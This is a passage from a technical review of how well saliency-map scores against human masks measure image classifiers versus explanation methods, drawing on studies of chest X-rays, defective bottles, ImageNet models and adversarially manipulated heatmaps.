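The explanation method also affects the score, since the last three rows are about as large as the first two. For mass accuracy, the methods even span a wider range (0.082, from LRP to SmoothGrad) than the architectures (0.058). This comparison is a bit unfair because the tuning worked poorly for LRP and in one case did not converge, so the LRP coefficient partly reflects a failed optimisation. Without LRP, the architectures span a modestly wider range than the methods.

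The p-values are mostly below 10⁻¹⁸, but they are calculated with images as the unit of evidence and don't account for variation between training runs. Baniecki and colleagues trained each network from a single random seed, the number that fixes its initial weights and other random choices. "Swin" in the regression therefore refers to a couple of particular Swin networks and their tuned copies, and another seed might have given different coefficients.

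A more basic problem is that the regression predicts how much tuning can change a score, whereas the claim containing "primarily" is about the score itself. Testing that claim requires scoring several explanation methods on several classifiers, in every combination.

A study of defective glass bottles happens to contain a small table of this kind. Rezvani Boroujeni, Saraf and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Attention Supervision for Defect Localization*, trained four convolutional networks to detect defects, with five seeds each. They scored two kinds of map against the defect masks. One was Grad-CAM and the other a cruder map, which just averages all the small grids in the last convolutional layer. Their score is the probability that a random defect pixel ranks above a random normal one, so chance is 0.5. These are the results for ordinary training on real images:

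| Classifier | Average of the last layer | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.464 | 0.543 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.563 | 0.623 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 0.552 | 0.749 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.680 | 0.877 |

Changing the classifier changes the Grad-CAM score by up to 0.33, while changing the method on one classifier changes the score by at most 0.20. These results fit the claim that the score depends "primarily" on the classifier. But the table covers only two related methods and nine held-out defect images per seed, and ResNet50 was by far the worst at detecting defects. It is safer to say that the classifier's influence is at least of the same order as the method's.

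### Did the network change, or only its heatmap?

The main objection to the X-ray experiment is that the tuning may have changed the output of Grad-CAM without changing how the network uses the image. A network has millions of weights, so training could find a way to do this. Baniecki and colleagues modified the heatmaps directly, so they may not be able to infer from them that the classifiers differ in where their evidence lies.

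Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) showed that this can happen. Their paper, *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, introduced the technique that the X-ray study later adapted. One of their penalties pulls every heatmap towards a fixed frame around the edge of the picture. It has the same form as L_align, but uses the same target for all images. After this training, Grad-CAM highlighted the frame in 82% to 97% of 10,000 ImageNet pictures, depending on the network, and the top-1 accuracy of the three networks fell by at most two percentage points. The researchers also used another penalty, with pictures containing both an elephant and a firetruck, to make VGG19, an older convolutional network, produce an elephant heatmap that marked the firetruck.

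Heo and colleagues tested whether their manipulation had changed how the network classified images, and not just its heatmap. They used a DenseNet-121 trained so that Grad-CAM would give low values to the pixels it had originally ranked highest. Following Samek and colleagues' procedure, they disturbed the highest-ranked regions of each image first. When the original network's heatmap set the order, the classification scores of the original and manipulated networks fell almost identically. When they used the manipulated network's own heatmap instead, its score fell less than with a random order. The manipulated network was evidently still relying on much the same pixels as before, and its new heatmap was wrong.

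They also explain that two networks can classify nearly all the same pictures correctly and still have very different gradients at those pictures, because accuracy depends on which side of the decision boundary a picture falls, while gradients depend on the boundary's local shape. Grad-CAM, LRP and the plain gradient all use gradients in some form, so their explanations can differ too.

If the two X-ray networks also use the same pixels, their heatmaps can't both be faithful, because one often hits the disease (a hit rate of 0.58) and the other almost always misses it (0.03). The experiment would then have exposed a fault in Grad-CAM, which is nearly the opposite of what Baniecki and colleagues concluded. Their weaker claim holds either way, because the score still measures the pipeline as a whole.

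Their results fit both accounts, partly because they scored each tuned network only with the method they had tuned it against. Applying a second method would have been an easy first check. When Heo and colleagues trained networks to put Grad-CAM's attribution on the frame, LRP maps of the same networks met the criterion in fewer than 6% of pictures. Plain gradient maps met it in 92% of pictures on DenseNet-121 but in none on the other two networks.

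SmoothGrad is an exception. Heo and colleagues lost around 10% of top-5 accuracy before the SmoothGrad maps looked convincingly fooled, and they concluded that methods that combine gradients from many points are much harder to fool. Yet in the X-ray study, SmoothGrad changed more than the plain gradient did. One possible explanation, which nobody has checked, is that the SmoothGrad tuning actually changed which pixels those networks use, since an average over many noisy copies is hard to shift without changing how the network behaves on images close to the original.

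### The test that would decide

The direct check is to cover the radiologist's region and see what happens to the class score. Let x be an X-ray with the disease and x̃ the same X-ray with the marked region replaced by plausible healthy tissue. For each of the three networks, compute

d = f(x) − f(x̃).

| Outcome | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| d is about equal in all three networks | Only the heatmaps moved, and Grad-CAM misreports at least one network |
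| d is large after tuning towards the mask and near zero after tuning away | The networks moved, and Grad-CAM reported it |
| d differs, but much less than the hit rates do | Both happened |

The networks may produce scores on different scales, so the test should compare each drop with the drop from covering an equally large region elsewhere. It should also cover the outside of the mask, and then both parts, because covering one region has little effect if either suffices alone, as with the two sheep. Baniecki and colleagues did not run such a test on their tuned networks.

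In the closest study, *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024) had a different aim, which was to stop classifiers from using backgrounds. They put a small geometric shape matched to the class in the background of each training picture and trained several networks with penalties on background attribution. Then they tested the networks with the shapes as in training, with no shapes, and with shapes from the wrong class. These are the results for three dog breeds as F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into one number with a maximum of 1.

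| Training | Shapes as in training | No shapes | Wrong shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.926 | 0.419 | 0.071 |
| With a penalty on Grad-CAM maps | 0.935 | 0.445 | 0.100 |
| With a penalty on input gradients | 0.851 | 0.548 | 0.299 |
| With a penalty on LRP maps | 0.548 | 0.553 | 0.548 |

The network trained against its LRP maps did not depend on the shapes at all. Its score is low only because the breeds are hard to learn from 501 pictures, and an ordinary network trained without shapes did no better (0.556). The network trained against its Grad-CAM maps depended on the shapes almost as much as the ordinary one. The pattern was milder for photographs of faces. When the shapes were wrong, the Grad-CAM-trained network's score fell from 0.886 to 0.633, and the ordinary network's fell from 0.974 to 0.398.

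Bassi and colleagues were promoting the LRP approach, and it isn't clear from the F1 scores whether the penalty failed to change the Grad-CAM maps or changed them without changing what the network relied on. Still, the result raises doubts about the X-ray experiment, whose most striking numbers come from tuning against Grad-CAM. It also shows that training against LRP can change what a network relies on, so the LRP tuning in the twelve pipelines probably failed because of its set-up.

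The bottle study has a similar finding. Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues also trained their networks with a penalty that pulled the average of the last layer towards the defect mask. With synthetic defect images added to the training data, the penalty raised that map's score on EfficientNetB0 from 0.531 to 0.627. The same networks' Grad-CAM score went from 0.752 to 0.772, which is within the noise. Across the four architectures, Grad-CAM improved significantly only on ResNet50, from 0.543 to 0.579 on real data, and the study doesn't correct for its many comparisons. Defect detection didn't change significantly in any setting. Training on one map mostly improved that map's score, so a reader who saw only that score would overestimate how much the network had changed.

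### Retraining only the last layer

Experiments that never train on heatmaps avoid this objection. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) froze all but the final classification layer of pre-trained networks, then trained that layer with one of two losses, neither of which uses heatmaps or masks. Cross-entropy, the standard loss, compares the classes with one another, while binary cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question.

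They measured localisation mainly by joining pictures of different classes into a grid and computing the share of positive attribution that falls on the correct picture. For LRP on a ResNet-50 pre-trained with DINO, which needs no labels, this share rose from 52% to 92%, while accuracy fell from 71.2% to 70.6%. With CLIP, which learns from captioned images, the share rose from 19% to 51%.

Gairola and colleagues report the scores of several methods for a ResNet-50 pre-trained with ordinary labels. In the table, Input × Gradient is the plain gradient multiplied by the pixel's value.

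| Method | Cross-entropy | Binary cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 16 | 42 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14 | 28 |
| Input × Gradient | 10 | 18 |
| LRP | 9 | 32 |

The two classifiers are identical below the last layer and have accuracies of 75.5% and 75.6%. Yet LRP is the worst of the four methods on one and the second best on the other. If a researcher compared the methods on only one classifier, the ranking would depend on a training choice that few people would think to mention.

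The mass accuracy can differ between two classifiers that always give the same probabilities. Softmax, the formula that turns class scores into probabilities, gives the same probabilities when the same amount is added to every class score, so the cross-entropy is also the same for the shifted and unshifted layer. Suppose the last layer receives two features, "animal" and "grass", and both equal 1 for a picture of a sheep. The sheep score weights them 2 and 0, and the sofa score weights them 0 and 0, so the scores are 2 and 0 and the probability of "sheep" is 0.88. Adding 3 to the grass weight of both classes raises the scores to 5 and 3 but leaves the probability at 0.88. The probabilities also stay the same for every other picture. But a method that divides the sheep score among the features gives grass none of it before the change and 3 out of 5 after it, so the mass accuracy falls from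 1 to 0.4.

Gairola and colleagues constructed such a pair of layers for a real network. LRP scored 65.7% on one and 11.9% on the other, although the two give identical predictions for every input. Both maps can be faithful to the sheep score, but that score has meaning only relative to the scores of the other classes. The gap is therefore not evidence that LRP failed or that one classifier relies more on the background in its decisions. An explanation of the difference between the sheep score and the sofa score would give the grass zero in both cases. Binary cross-entropy removes most of the freedom to shift all the scores together, because adding a constant to every class score raises the loss for the wrong classes.

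These large numbers come from grids, but the effect on scores against human boxes can be much smaller. For a vision transformer pre-trained with DINO, changing the loss raised the grid score of an explanation method designed for transformers from 31% to 43%. The share of attribution inside the ImageNet boxes rose only from 77.5% to 77.7%, or from 40.2% to 41.7% for objects that fill less than a quarter of the picture. Across three transformers and three methods, no box score changed by more than 2.3 points. Grad-CAM on conventional networks didn't improve consistently either. So the choice of loss can reverse the result of a grid comparison, but there is little evidence that it does the same for comparisons with human boxes.

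Changing how a classifier is trained can also change its occlusion maps. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) compares ordinary networks with networks trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to the image. The ordinary network's occlusion maps were uninformative, while those of one adversarially trained network located the lesion well in all the examples shown. Since occlusion measures the effect of covering real pixels, this suggests that the training changed the network and not just its gradients. But the paper shows only a handful of pictures, and several of the other adversarially trained networks gave incoherent maps.

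### The same architecture with another seed

The smallest possible change is to train the same network again on the same data. Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, did this with DenseNet-121 on chest X-rays labelled for edema (fluid in the lungs), changing only the random seed or the order of the training images. To compare two networks, they trained a simple classifier to guess which network a heatmap came from. If its accuracy is m, the consistency of the pair is

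C = 1 − 2·|m − 0.5|,

which is 1 when the guesses are no better than a coin toss and 0 when they are always right. Average consistency was 0.33 for SHAP, a method that estimates each pixel's contribution by altering the input, and 0.17 for Integrated Gradients. These values correspond to guessing correctly about 83% and 92% of the time. The networks' accuracies varied by only about one percentage point around 76%.

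Watson and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps differ because the networks learn different features, not because of the explanation methods. Baniecki and colleagues cite this conclusion in support of their own argument, but it supports the argument less than it seems to, because the consistency measure detects any regular difference between heatmaps, however small. Two networks whose heatmaps agreed everywhere except for a faint, constant trace in one corner would have a consistency near 0 and nearly the same mask score. Watson and colleagues also didn't use human masks, so their study doesn't directly measure how mask scores change.

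Heatmaps appear to change less between seeds when their similarity is measured directly. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) compares ten seeds per architecture for networks that predict how authentic an image looks to people. LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's responses to altered images, produced heatmaps with an average pixel-level correlation of about 0.85 between seeds. Grad-CAM maps were also highly consistent. Vision transformers may be less stable. In *The Explainability Illusion* (2026), three seeds of one set-up, trained on the same data distribution, produced three different patterns, which the paper calls aligned, inverted and unexplainable. This adds to the doubts about the ViT and Swin coefficients in the X-ray regression, which come from one seed each.

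The best evidence on how retraining affects mask scores again comes from the bottle study. With real training images, the standard deviation of the Grad-CAM score across seeds was 0.02 to 0.09, depending on the architecture, partly because each seed had its own held-out images. This variation is small compared with the difference of 0.33 between architectures. But when Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues added 60 synthetic pictures of broken bottles to ConvNeXt-T's training data, its average Grad-CAM score fell from 0.877 to 0.680 and the standard deviation rose from 0.026 to 0.211. Its F1 score for detecting defects fell only slightly, from 0.988 to 0.982.

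## Do more accurate classifiers get higher scores?

The X-ray and bottle experiments showed that a mask score can change a great deal when only the classifier changes. The sheep-and-sofa example shows that a more accurate classifier doesn't always score higher, but scores could still usually rise with accuracy among networks trained in the ordinary way. If they do, the classifier's effect on the score is less of a problem, because a low score would usually mean a poor classifier.

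### Eleven classifiers and three kinds of mask

Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, compared 11 classifiers. They trained seven from scratch (four ResNets and three DenseNets of increasing depth). The other four were pretrained: a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a DenseNet-121 on chest X-rays, and two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16, on 14 million photographs. Each classifier sorted images into two classes in each of three datasets: X-rays of COVID-19 patients, photographs of pets, and X-rays showing pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). They trained every classifier with three random seeds and scored its explanations on 200 test images per seed.

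Their five explanation methods are the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, GradientSHAP and Feature Permutation. GradientSHAP resembles Integrated Gradients but uses random baselines and adds noise. Feature Permutation divides the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, swaps one patch at a time with the patch in the same position in other images, and measures how the output changes.

The table gives rank accuracy, from the lowest-scoring classifier to the highest. Chance level is again the mask's average share of the image.

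| | COVID-19 | Pets | Pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 0.181 | 0.297 | 0.014 |
| Plain gradient | 0.247–0.296 | 0.320–0.367 | 0.014–0.033 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.201–0.235 | 0.328–0.358 | 0.018–0.032 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.198–0.233 | 0.325–0.356 | 0.016–0.031 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.195–0.349 | 0.313–0.458 | 0.009–0.024 |
| Feature Permutation | 0.258–0.377 | 0.293–0.372 | 0.009–0.022 |
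| Classifier's AUC | 0.98–1.00 | 0.85–1.00 | 0.77–0.87 |

Many of these scores are close to chance. On the pets, most maps scored between 0.31 and 0.37, where chance is about 0.30. The pneumothorax scores are much lower, and Cedro and Chlebus call them near zero, though they note that such small masks can depress the score. Even so, the best pneumothorax score (0.033) is 2.4 times chance, compared with 1.5 times for the best pet score.

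Even 2.4 times chance is not much for a chest X-ray, because the disease can only be in the chest. If the lungs filled 40% of the image, a map with values placed at random only inside the lungs would score 0.014/0.4 = 0.035 on pneumothorax and 0.181/0.4 = 0.45 on COVID-19. Each is higher than any score for that disease in the study.

The classifiers' accuracy does little to explain the differences. On pneumothorax, the ResNet-50 trained from scratch had the lowest AUC, 0.77, and the two best classifiers had 0.87. All three got 0.017 with Grad-CAM. On the pets, the DenseNet with X-ray pre-training reached an AUC of only 0.85 but scored 0.357 with Grad-CAM, above the 0.313 of ViT-B/16, whose AUC was 1.00. (That DenseNet never met the criterion for finishing its training on pets, so it is an odd case.)

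Most AUCs on the pets are too close to 1 to rank the classifiers, but the validation loss, which also reflects confidence in the right answers, still separates them. The pre-trained ResNet-50 and the two transformers have losses of 0.01 or 0.02, while the others have 0.14 or more. With Grad-CAM, the pre-trained ResNet-50 has the highest score of all the classifiers, and the two transformers have the lowest.

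Cedro and Chlebus ran 90 statistical comparisons between smaller and larger networks of the same family, using rank accuracy and a second score. They found no significant difference in 48, and the largest network scored highest in only 11. These results don't settle whether more accurate classifiers get higher scores, because the larger networks were often no more accurate at classification. On pneumothorax, ViT-L/16 (303 million parameters) has an AUC of 0.80, while ResNet-18 (11 million) has an AUC of 0.86.

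The second score is their own proposal, Dual-Polarity Precision. It averages the share of positive attribution inside the mask and the share of negative attribution outside it. If the mask covers a share s of the image, an uninformative map with both signs gets

(s + (1 − s)) ÷ 2 = 0.5

at any mask size. The three gradient methods scored between 0.495 and 0.504 on every classifier. But a map that put all its attribution on the animal, positive and negative alike, would also get (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, so these results don't show that the maps were uninformative. Grad-CAM has no negative values, and Cedro and Chlebus give its baseline as 0. A uniform positive map would in fact get s/2, about 0.15 on the pets, and ViT-B/16 got 0.155.

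### Which matters more, the classifier or the method?

Whether the pet results seem to support the claim by Baniecki and colleagues that a mask comparison "primarily" evaluates the model depends on which method and classifier are chosen. Grad-CAM's score varies by 0.145 across the 11 classifiers (0.313 to 0.458), more than the 0.055 range across the five methods on ResNet-18 (0.313 to 0.368). But Integrated Gradients' score varies by only 0.030 across the classifiers, less than the 0.102 range across the five methods on the pre-trained ResNet-50.

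Using the whole table avoids this kind of selection. The classifier accounts for about 30% of the variance among the 55 average scores, and the explanation method for about 37%. The remaining 33% comes from particular combinations of the two, plus noise. Cedro and Chlebus did not run these comparisons, which are calculated from the published averages. The results fit the weaker claim, that the score describes the pipeline as a whole, much better than the claim that includes "primarily".

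The ranking of methods changes with the classifier. Grad-CAM scores higher than Integrated Gradients on ResNet-18 (0.368 to 0.347) but lower on ViT-B/16 (0.313 to 0.350). The ResNet-18 gap is smaller than Grad-CAM's standard deviation across seeds (0.03), but the pre-trained ResNet-50 has a larger gap in the same direction (0.458 to 0.358).

This reversal may come from a poor fit between Grad-CAM and the transformer, rather than from the transformer relying on the background. Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional layers, and Cedro and Chlebus had to adapt it to the transformers. When they shuffled the input pixels, the transformers' Grad-CAM maps hardly changed. This is only weak evidence of a poor fit, because their measure of change depends on how large the map's values are.

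### Two readings of the same low score

Cedro and Chlebus define explanation quality as agreement with the mask and conclude that larger networks do not reliably give better explanations. But when they discuss pneumothorax, they take low agreement as a sign that the classifiers may rely on imaging artefacts or other cues outside the marked region. This assumes that the maps are faithful to the classifiers, in which case a low score does not indicate a poor explanation.

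They did test, on the pet images only, whether the maps depend on what the network has learned. After they reset ten randomly chosen layers of the pre-trained ResNet-50, its plain gradient maps had almost no correlation with the originals. A faithful map has to pass this test, but passing it doesn't show that a map is faithful.

Grad-CAM's maps may also be too coarse to show the right evidence for pneumothorax, even when the classifier uses it. On the ResNets and DenseNets, each cell of the map covers 1,024 pixels (32 by 32), while the average pneumothorax mask covers 709.

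### Larger collections of ImageNet classifiers

Eleven classifiers with similar AUCs are a weak test of whether accuracy matters. *Explanation Alignment*, by Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, covers a much wider range, with 195 ready-made ImageNet classifiers whose accuracies differ by more than 25 percentage points. They scored the plain gradient on all of them, and Grad-CAM on the 150 with convolutional layers, against human-drawn boxes. Some highly accurate classifiers scored low, and some inaccurate ones scored high. Bang and colleagues suggest that a classifier can use only the pixels on an object, such as an apple, and still use them badly, for example by responding just to the colour red.

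The score also did not predict how well a classifier's features carried over to CIFAR-100, another photo collection, with one training example per class. The explanation method had a large effect on the score. IoU ranged from 0 to 0.2 with the plain gradient and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM. Transformers scored lower than convolutional networks, but Bang and colleagues warn against comparing the two, because gradient maps of transformers tend to highlight rectangular patches.

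Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, even found a negative relation among the more accurate networks. They used graded human maps instead of outlines, taken from a game in which people reveal the parts of a picture that help a partner recognise the object. They correlated these with the plain gradient maps of 84 networks and divided each correlation by the agreement among people. DenseNet121 had the highest agreement, 38%, and among networks more accurate than it, agreement fell as accuracy rose. ConvNeXt, the most accurate network at 85.8%, reached 22%, the same as a network with an accuracy of 63%. The researchers also scored the average of all the human maps, using this one map for every picture. It mostly marks the centre, yet it did at least as well as half of the networks.

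The decline could come from the plain gradient rather than from the classifiers. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that it persists when the maps are shrunk by a factor of 16, so pixel-level noise doesn't fully explain it. Fel and colleagues provide better evidence with an experiment that uses no heatmaps of the networks. They showed people and networks pictures in which only part of the important region was visible, and asked whether there was an animal. The more accurate networks again resembled people less in how their answers improved as more of the region appeared. This suggests that at least part of the decline comes from the classifiers.

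The trade-off can be avoided. When Fel and colleagues added a penalty for disagreeing with the human maps, a vision transformer's agreement rose from 28.7% to 72.6% and its accuracy rose by 4%. It also behaved more like people in the animal test, although they hadn't trained it for that. Unlike in some of the manipulation experiments, training on heatmaps changed the model's behavior as well as its heatmaps.

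### Accuracy from the wrong evidence

It is easiest to see why a more accurate classifier can get a lower score when researchers know what the classifier has learned. Bang and colleagues put a small coloured square in the corner of images of handwritten digits. They trained one network on images where the colour matched the digit and another on images with random colours. On test images with matching colours, the first network was more accurate (99.6% against 98.1%), but the peak of its plain gradient map fell on the digit in only 4.8% of images, compared with 69.9% for the second network.

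The classifier caused the low score. Its accuracy dropped to 46.1% when the colours were random, and its explanation map peaked on the square in 93.7% of images. The explanation method was broadly right, but it scored very poorly against the mask of the digit.

Bang and colleagues ran a similar experiment without artificial squares, training a network on photographs in which nearly all the smiling people had black hair. On a test set with a similar bias, it was 93.6% accurate, slightly better than a network trained on balanced data (91.8%). On balanced test data, its accuracy was only 66.2%. The biased network's Grad-CAM peak never fell on the mouth, while the other network's did in 26.3% of images.

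They then trained three copies of the network on the balanced data. The copies had accuracies of 92% or 93%, but very different scores depending on which part of the face served as the mask:

| Network | Peak on the mouth | Peak on the nose | Peak on the skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84.0% | 2.0% | 99.4% |
| B | 0.2% | 54.3% | 100.0% |
| C | 39.0% | 29.8% | 99.9% |

The difference between A and B would be huge if the mask were the mouth, and would disappear if it were all the skin. Bang and colleagues conclude that the networks use different features. They may be right, but the nose is next to the mouth and Grad-CAM is coarse, so a small shift of the peak could account for some of the difference. Rerunning the networks with the mouth covered would help settle whether they use different features.

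### Less accurate networks with better-looking maps

Adversarial training against misleading changes to the image usually reduces accuracy. Nielsen and colleagues note from earlier research that it also tends to produce maps that look better to people. In *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022) measured both effects on five architectures. They drew a box around the highlighted region of each map and counted how often its IoU with the human box exceeded 0.5. To make the test harder, they left out objects that fill more than half the picture. They kept only images that both versions of a network classified correctly. All numbers are percentages, with the ordinary network first and the adversarially trained one second.

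| Architecture | Accuracy | Plain gradient | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.6 → 39.8 | 43.0 → 46.3 | 35.3 → 35.8 |
| GoogLeNet | 69.8 → 50.9 | 48.3 → 52.5 | 68.7 → 69.4 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 71.9 → 50.4 | 47.3 → 50.6 | 71.1 → 69.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.2 → 56.3 | 36.5 → 54.1 | 66.1 → 67.2 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1 → 66.1 | 36.0 → 56.1 | 69.5 → 70.9 |

Adversarial training lowered every network's accuracy by 11 to 22 points but raised its score with the plain gradient. Grad-CAM scores changed by less than two points. The gains more likely came from less noisy gradients than from classifiers relying more on the object, because greater reliance on the object should probably have raised Grad-CAM scores too.

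Among the ordinary networks, the relation between accuracy and score also depends on the explanation method. The two most accurate networks score lowest with the plain gradient but score well with Grad-CAM. Fel and colleagues used only the plain gradient, so the decline they found might have been smaller with another method.

In this study, the score depends more on the explanation method than on the classifier. The methods' average scores across networks range from 31.6% to 62.3%, while the networks' average scores across methods range only from 41.8% to 53.3%. This is further evidence against the claim that the score primarily measures the classifier.

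Nielsen and colleagues asked whether the better-looking maps of robust networks are also more faithful. Their test, EvalAttAI, adds a small multiple of the attribution map a to the image, again and again:

xₛ₊₁ = xₛ + 0.1·a.

If the map marks what the classifier is sensitive to, small changes guided by the map should reduce accuracy faster than random noise does. One study used this test to compare an ordinary ResNet18 with one trained on noisy images and with a Bayesian network, which tracks the uncertainty of its weights. It found no general advantage for the two robust networks across one dataset of photographs and three of medical images, although the Bayesian network did consistently better with the plain gradient. The test suits gradient methods because it measures the effect of small changes, and neither robust network had adversarial training. The results therefore don't settle whether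 more plausible maps are more faithful for the networks in the table, but they give no reason to assume so.

Nourelahi and colleagues conclude that higher accuracy is not associated with better localisation. Their 12 networks include two more ResNet-50s, trained on a mix of ordinary and misleading images. The rank correlation between accuracy and average box score, calculated from their published averages, is about −0.2, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few networks. Without the two AlexNets, which are both inaccurate and low-scoring, it is about −0.8, largely because the adversarially trained networks combine low accuracy with high scores. Such a correlation depends mostly on the choice of networks. Arras and colleagues, and researchers working on chest X-rays, found higher scores on images where a classifier was more confident, but this compares images rather than classifiers.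 Very weak classifiers may tend to score badly, as the AlexNets do, but among competent ones accuracy is almost no help in predicting the mask score.

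## Did the chest X-ray benchmarks find fault with the methods or the classifiers?

Two studies of chest X-rays concluded that doctors should be wary of heatmaps. Both compared heatmaps with regions that radiologists had marked, and the heatmaps matched those regions much less closely than other radiologists or networks trained to locate the disease did. The classifiers were reasonably accurate, but accuracy doesn't reliably show which parts of an image a classifier uses. The low scores could therefore be the fault of the explanation methods, the classifiers or both.

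### Three radiologists against seven explanation methods

Adriel Saporta and colleagues created the CheXlocalize masks for a study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in October 2022. They trained their classifiers on CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays, and tested them on 668 X-rays from other patients. Two radiologists outlined ten findings in the test images, ranging from an enlarged heart to support devices such as pacemakers and tubes. Three other radiologists then outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each. The researchers scored this second group's work the same way as the heatmaps and used the result as a human benchmark.

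The seven explanation methods were Grad-CAM, the related Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM, Integrated Gradients, LRP, occlusion, and DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference image. Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Integrated Gradients ran on all three architectures (DenseNet-121, ResNet-152 and Inception-v4), while the other four methods ran only on DenseNet-121. Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121 generally did best, so the detailed comparison with the radiologists covers only that combination.

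Grad-CAM's average hit rate was about 0.57, 29.4% lower than the radiologists' 0.814. It was significantly worse on seven of the ten findings and significantly better on none. Its IoU was 24.0% lower on average. By that score, it was significantly worse on five findings and significantly better on two, atelectasis and consolidation (lung tissue that has filled with fluid or other material). Lung lesions had the widest gap on both scores, 66% for hit rate and 76% for IoU.

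Good classification did not guarantee a good localisation score. The classifier recognised support devices with an AUC of 0.969, one of its best results, but Grad-CAM's peak fell on the device in only 35.5% of cases, compared with 93.3% for the radiologists.

Some of the outlines are uncertain. For consolidation, the radiologists' chosen point fell inside their colleagues' outline only 51% of the time. Their average IoU was highest for an enlarged heart, at 0.72.

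The results also depend on which images are included. The radiologists knew which findings were present and the classifier didn't, so Saporta and colleagues computed IoU only on images that had both a radiologist's outline and a heatmap region. On those images, Grad-CAM's IoU for consolidation was 128% higher than the radiologists'. In a first version of the analysis, it was 41% lower, probably because that version also included the classifier's mistakes.

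*MedicalPatchNet*, which uses the same masks, shows that the choice of which images to score can reverse a ranking. On images with both an outline and a highlighted region, Grad-CAM++ had a higher IoU than the paper's own maps (0.238 against 0.168). Including images with a highlighted region but no disease, or a disease but no highlighted region, reversed the order (0.054 against 0.069). These added images always get an IoU of zero, so the second score partly measures how well the pipeline distinguishes diseased images from healthy ones.

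### Lesion size, shape and the classifier's confidence

Saporta and colleagues used regressions to find out when Grad-CAM did badly. They rescaled each property of a lesion to run from 0 to 1, so each coefficient is the expected change in IoU as that property goes from its lowest value to its highest.

| Property | Change in IoU |
|---|---|
| Size | +0.566 |
| Elongation (length of the enclosing rectangle ÷ its width) | −0.425 |
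| Irregularity (share of that rectangle that the lesion leaves empty) | −0.256 |
| Number of separate lesions | −0.115 (not significant) |

The gap to the radiologists was also wider for small and elongated lesions. Saporta and colleagues suspected that the cause was Grad-CAM's coarse 14-by-14 grid, which they enlarged to about 2,000 by 2,000 pixels. Each cell is then about 143 pixels wide, so Grad-CAM can't closely outline a small nodule or a thin tube even if the classifier relies on nothing else. This would be a fault in the method. But small lesions may also be harder for classifiers to detect, and classifiers may rely more on other evidence in those cases. The regressions can't separate these explanations.

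The link between the classifier's confidence and IoU is weaker evidence that the classifier matters than it looks, because the researchers partly built it into the calculation. Across 2,365 combinations of image and finding, higher confidence went with higher IoU (a rank correlation of 0.285). But the researchers emptied the heatmap region whenever the classifier's probability was below a cut-off, so a diseased image with a low probability got an IoU of zero whatever its map looked like. The hit rate avoids this problem because every map has a peak, and confidence correlated positively with the hit rate for only four of the ten findings.

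### Networks trained to find the disease

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, ran a wider range of tests but covered only two diseases, pneumothorax and pneumonia. They tested eight explanation methods, mainly on an InceptionV3 classifier. The methods were the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation (which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network), guided backpropagation combined with Grad-CAM, and XRAI (which divides the image into regions and merges those with the most attribution).

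Their mask score treats the map as a ranking of pixels. At each point in the ranking, precision is the share of pixels ranked so far that lie inside the mask, and recall is the share of the mask found so far. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). A perfect ranking gets 1, and a random one gets roughly the mask's share of the picture.

Arun and colleagues chose a demanding lower baseline, an "average mask" that combines all the masks in the training and validation data and is the same for every patient. The upper baselines were a U-Net for pneumothorax and a RetinaNet for pneumonia, both trained directly on the human masks or boxes.

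| Map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst method (smoothed Integrated Gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average mask | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained on masks or boxes | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The average mask is a fixed picture of where a disease usually occurs. XRAI was the only method that beat it on either disease, and the other seven methods all did worse than it on pneumonia.

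The U-Net shows that the X-rays contain enough information to locate a pneumothorax much better than the heatmaps did, but not that the heatmaps misrepresent the classifier. The U-Net was trained on masks, while the classifier was trained only on labels and could use any feature that predicted them. The two networks detected pneumothorax about equally well, with AUCs of 0.893 and 0.889, so learning the outlines would have done little to improve the classifier's accuracy.

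### Three tests that compare maps with maps

Arun and colleagues also ran three tests that need no human masks. In the randomisation test, they replaced the classifier's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer, and measured how similar the new map was to the old one. A method passed if the two maps ended up less similar than maps of two different X-rays. The repeatability test compared maps from two training runs of InceptionV3, and the reproducibility test compared maps from InceptionV3 and DenseNet-121. They measured similarity with SSIM, which is 1 for identical images. The table shows the results for two of the methods, with pneumothorax first and pneumonia second.

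| Test | Uses a human mask? | XRAI | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beats the average mask | Yes | pass, pass | fail, fail |
| Changes when the weights are random | No | fail, fail | pass, pass |
| Repeatability above 0.5 | No | pass, pass | fail, pass |
| Reproducibility above 0.5 | No | fail, pass | fail, pass |

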